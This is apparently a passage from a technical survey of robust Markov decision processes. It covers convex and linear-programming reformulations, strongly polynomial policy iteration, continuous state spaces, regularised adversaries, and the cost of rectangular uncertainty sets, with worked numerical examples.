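In a known environment, V is the largest function that satisfies V(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′) for every state-action pair, so a linear programme can compute it. In a robust problem, the right-hand side contains a maximum over P. The points below a maximum of linear functions, such as |x|, don't form a convex set. Reversing the inequality doesn't help, because the minimum over actions then makes the feasible set nonconvex.

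Grand-Clément and Petrik found a way round this in 2025 for s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément's notes sketch the steps, which in terms of costs are:

1. Add a small penalty for policies that differ from choosing all A actions equally often. The penalty is 1/b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It raises the optimal cost by at most log A / (b(1 − γ)).
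2. Exchange the minimum and maximum in each state. The minimum over action probabilities then has a closed formula, a smooth approximation to the cost of the best action.
3. Replace V(s) by x(s) = exp(−bV(s)).

The Bellman equation becomes

x(s) = min over P_s of (1/A) Σₐ exp(−b c(s, a)) Π x(s′)^(γP_s(s′|a)), with the product over next states s′.

Each product is a concave function of x, because its exponents are non-negative and sum to γ, which is less than 1. Sums and minima of concave functions are concave, so the points x for which each x(s) is at most the right-hand side form a convex set. Maximising Σ x(s) over that set gives the solution.

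The reformulation is hard to solve numerically because it involves extremely small numbers. With two actions and γ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.1 requires b ≈ 69. An action that costs 1 then has the coefficient 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a state with a total cost of 10 has x = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Halving the allowed error squares both numbers, making x too small for standard floating-point arithmetic to represent. The reformulation proves that the nonconvexity can be removed, but value iteration is more practical.

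For sa-rectangular sets with flat sides, Grand-Clément also derives an exact linear programme. It needs a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy, so 20 states with two actions each would take about a million blocks.

### Exact solutions at a fixed discount factor

Value iteration gives an approximate answer quickly but can take a long time to find the exact one. Two actions may differ in value only in the fiftieth decimal place, and the iteration must continue until its error is small enough to show which is better. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this because its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of states and actions. Several 2026 results give such algorithms for sa-rectangular sets, provided that the discount factor is a fixed constant rather than part of the input.

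*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves this for policy iteration when each transition probability may differ from its estimate by at most some δ. The worst distribution in such a set is easy to find by sorting the next states by cost and moving as much probability as the limits allow from the lowest-cost states to the highest-cost ones. For example, if three next states have costs 5, 2 and 0 and estimated probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, then with δ = 0.1 the worst probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raise the expected cost from 2.3 to 2.8.

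The hard part was bounding the number of policies the method goes through. An earlier paper had claimed a polynomial bound by treating the problem as a game in which the adversary picks a corner of the uncertainty set. Asadi and colleagues point out that the number of corners can be exponential. A single state-action pair with 20 possible next states can have 184,756. Their proof instead tracks how much probability the adversary has yet to move. It also uses a combinatorial theorem about sums of signed numbers. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently proved a stronger version of that theorem.

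In later work on L_p sets, Asadi separated the policy's part of the problem from the adversary's. For any compact sa-rectangular set, with n states and m actions, policy iteration evaluates at most on the order of

nm × log(1 − γ)/log γ

policies. The last factor is about 22 for γ = 0.9 and 458 for γ = 0.99, which is why the discount factor must stay fixed. The total time then depends on how fast one can evaluate a policy exactly. For L₁ and L∞ sets, the evaluation takes on the order of n³ log² n iterations, which for L∞ improves the earlier bound by a factor of n.

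For L₂ sets, exact evaluation runs into square roots. If the distribution may lie anywhere within Euclidean distance δ of the estimate, and no probability reaches zero, the worst expected cost is the estimated one plus

δ × √(Σ (V(s′) − V̄)²),

where V̄ is the plain average of V over the possible next states. Comparing a policy's cost with a threshold can then require deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a whole number. Computer scientists have looked for a polynomial-time method for this since 1976 without finding one. Asadi proved that evaluation is at least as hard as the corresponding problem with pth roots for every integer p above 1.

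*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* extends the strongly polynomial bounds to three more kinds of sa-rectangular set: those defined by a separate interval for each probability, by weighted L₁ distances, and by Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move between states. It also gives an exact linear programme of polynomial size for every sa-rectangular set described by linear constraints, again at a fixed discount factor. The programme avoids the nonconvex Bellman inequalities by encoding a bounded number of policy-iteration steps, each of which evaluates a policy and then improves it. Its solutions give the robust minimum and all the optimal stationary policies, without the approximation in Grand-Clément and Petrik's version.

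Both restrictions matter. If the discount factor were part of the input, an efficiently constructed linear programme of polynomial size would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, which are two-player games on graphs. No such algorithm is known. An s-rectangular problem with rational data can also have an irrational solution, like the visitor's √3 − 1. A linear programme with rational coefficients has a rational optimal solution if it has any, so it can't give the visitor's policy exactly.

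### Continuous state spaces

A stock level or the position of a drone can take infinitely many values, so no table can hold V. The usual remedy is to approximate V by a weighted sum of a few chosen functions and fit the weights after each update. In robust problems, these iterations can diverge even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. The Bellman update shrinks the largest error over all states, but the fitting step minimises the average squared error and may increase the largest error enough to cancel that reduction.

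Earlier convergence proofs therefore restricted the uncertainty set severely. One required that no environment make any next state more than 1/γ times as likely as it is under a reference model, which allows an increase of at most 11% when γ = 0.9. Others required the set to have a diameter of order 1 − γ.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does without these conditions for one kind of s-rectangular set. The modeller supplies K environments, such as simulators with low, normal and peak demand, and the adversary picks a weighted average of them in each state. The adversary therefore chooses only K weights per state, however many next states there are. The method needs only samples from the simulators. It takes about 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best value, up to logarithmic factors and the error of the approximating functions.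 No method that learns only from samples can improve on that order, even with a single simulator and so no adversary.

The set is larger than the list of simulators. A firm that doesn't know its demand rate faces the same rate at every stock level, but this adversary can choose peak demand when stocks are low and low demand when they are high. The guarantee covers the firm's actual problem, but it may be too cautious.

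### Penalising the environment

Another approach discourages the adversary from straying instead of restricting where it can go. *Regularisation* replaces the worst-case cost by

F(π) = max over P of [J(π, P) − τD(P)],

where D(P) measures how far P lies from a nominal model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty curves strongly enough, only one environment attains the maximum. Kitamura and colleagues list regularised problems among those in which subgradient descent reaches the minimum, but this is the minimum of F and not of the original worst-case cost.

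The Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the change easy to see. Suppose the adversary pays τ times the divergence from the nominal distribution p̂ at every step and may choose any distribution. The expected future cost in the Bellman equation then becomes

τ log Σ p̂(s′) exp(V(s′)/τ).

This average gives extra weight to high-cost states. Suppose a machine breaks with nominal probability 0.1 and a breakdown costs 1 more than working. The adversary raises the probability only to 0.109 for τ = 10, but to 0.23 for τ = 1 and 0.86 for τ = 0.25. Each choice is unique. The owner is in effect solving a risk-averse problem in the nominal environment.

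By the definition of F, the cost of a policy π in any environment P is at most F(π) + τD(P), so the policy's guarantee weakens gradually as the true environment moves away from the nominal one. A hard uncertainty set gives the same guarantee everywhere inside the set and none outside it. If one keeps the hard set and adds a penalty that never exceeds δ within it, the policy that minimises F has a worst-case cost within δ of the robust minimum.

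For uncertainty sets that link the states, a small penalty may not make the worst environment unique. In the boat example, suppose a fixed penalty is subtracted from the cost whenever the adversary chooses the environment with B downstream. Depending on the policy, that environment's cost before the penalty is up to 3.11 higher than the other's. With any penalty below 3.11, each environment is the worst for some policies and the two tie for others. With a larger penalty, the adversary always keeps A downstream, so the designer solves an ordinary problem with a known river.

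### What rectangularity costs

The loss from ignoring a link between states depends on the problem. It is zero for the boat and about 6% of the guaranteed cost for the machine with the unknown alloy. Even for that machine, the best policy for the enlarged set, which is to always service, costs less than the mixture if the parts turn out to be soft.

Rectangular sets can be much more conservative when there are many independent errors, because they allow all the errors to take their worst values together. Gadot and colleagues argue this for uncertain rewards with known transitions, and report that policies trained against linked errors behaved less cautiously in their experiments. Their formula for the worst case allows a direct comparison between rectangular sets and sets with linked errors.

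Suppose a policy takes one action in each of 100 states. The estimated costs of these actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, and γ = 0.9. A ball around the estimates contains the true costs with probability 95% if its radius is 0.33. A rectangular set has the same coverage if it allows an error of 0.104 in each state. The two sets add the following amounts to the policy's expected cost:

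| Where the policy spends its time | Ball | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 100 states | 0.33 | 1.04 |
| Almost entirely in one state | 3.35 | 1.04 |

The rectangular set is about three times as pessimistic as the ball for the policy that visits all states equally, but the ball is more pessimistic for the policy that stays in one state, because the adversary can concentrate all the allowed error there. At a given level of confidence, rectangular sets are therefore not always more cautious than balls, and they are too cautious mainly for policies that spread their visits across states.

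Linked states can also make memory useful, even when the uncertainty set is convex. In an example from Grand-Clément, again with rewards converted to costs, every day is wet with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other days. Each day a forecaster predicts whether tomorrow will be like today. Predicting "same" has a cost of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Predicting "change" has a cost of −1 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The adversary can pick any p from 0 to 1, so the set is convex, but p is the same after a wet day as after a dry one, which links the two states.

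The best stationary policy predicts "same" with probability 2/3, which loses 1/3 a day on average whatever p is. With γ = 0.9, the total loss is 3.33. A forecaster with a memory can follow this policy for two days, then always predict the second day's weather. If p is near 0 or 1, that prediction is almost always right. The expected loss from then on is p(1 − p) a day, which is at most 1/4, so the worst-case total falls to 2.66. One day's observation cuts the worst-case loss by 20% because what the forecaster learns in one state is useful in the other.

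### How far rectangularity can be weakened

Grand-Clément also examines which uncertainty sets allow dynamic programming. For a compact set, the convex hull must be s-rectangular for the robust Bellman equation to give the correct minimum over that hull for every cost table, starting distribution and discount factor.

The machine with the unknown alloy illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the cost table charges 1 if the machine is broken tomorrow and makes servicing prohibitively expensive. Only tomorrow's cost counts, and the machine starts in either state with equal probability. The equation takes the worst alloy for each state separately and finds a cost of 0.2 in both. But with any one alloy, the two probabilities of "broken" sum to 0.2, so the true expected cost is 0.1. Whenever the hull isn't a product over states, there is a cost table for which the equation similarly overstates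 the cost by using a combination missing from the hull.

The convex hull matters here because some environments in a set never affect the worst case. For example, with two states and one action, the probability of moving to the first state might be either 0 or 1 from each state. The four resulting environments form an s-rectangular set. Adding the environment in which both probabilities are 1/2 makes the set non-rectangular, but doesn't change its convex hull or any policy's worst case.

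Asking only for a single policy that is best from every starting distribution is a weaker demand than asking for a Bellman equation, but Grand-Clément proves that it still requires rectangularity. If a compact, convex uncertainty set guarantees such a policy for every cost table and discount factor, even if the policy may use memory, then the set is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the hull of the set must be sa-rectangular.

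These theorems leave one opening, since they consider every possible cost table, including tables in which the cost depends on the next state. Without such costs, the r-rectangular sets, in which all the rows of the table are averages of a few shared factors, also allow dynamic programming:

V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + γ Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) × max over wᵢ of Σ wᵢ(s′)V(s′)].

As in policy evaluation, the same factors are worst for every state, so sharing them causes no conflict. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 factors, sharing also reduces the number of inner problems solved in each iteration from 10,000 to 20. The forecaster's problem is r-rectangular too, with a single factor, but the equation doesn't apply because its costs depend on tomorrow's weather.

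This exception is narrower than it looks. Grand-Clément shows that, when costs don't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case cost over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. Sharing factors therefore doesn't by itself improve a policy's guarantee. If r-rectangular models give less cautious policies in practice, as they did in the 2018 comparison with s-rectangular models, the reason must be that the sets were smaller, for instance because a few factors can be estimated more precisely than thousands of separate rows. Li and colleagues cite a more general result: whenever the dynamic programming equation gives the right worst-case cost for every policy, some s-rectangular set gives the same values and the same optimal policy.
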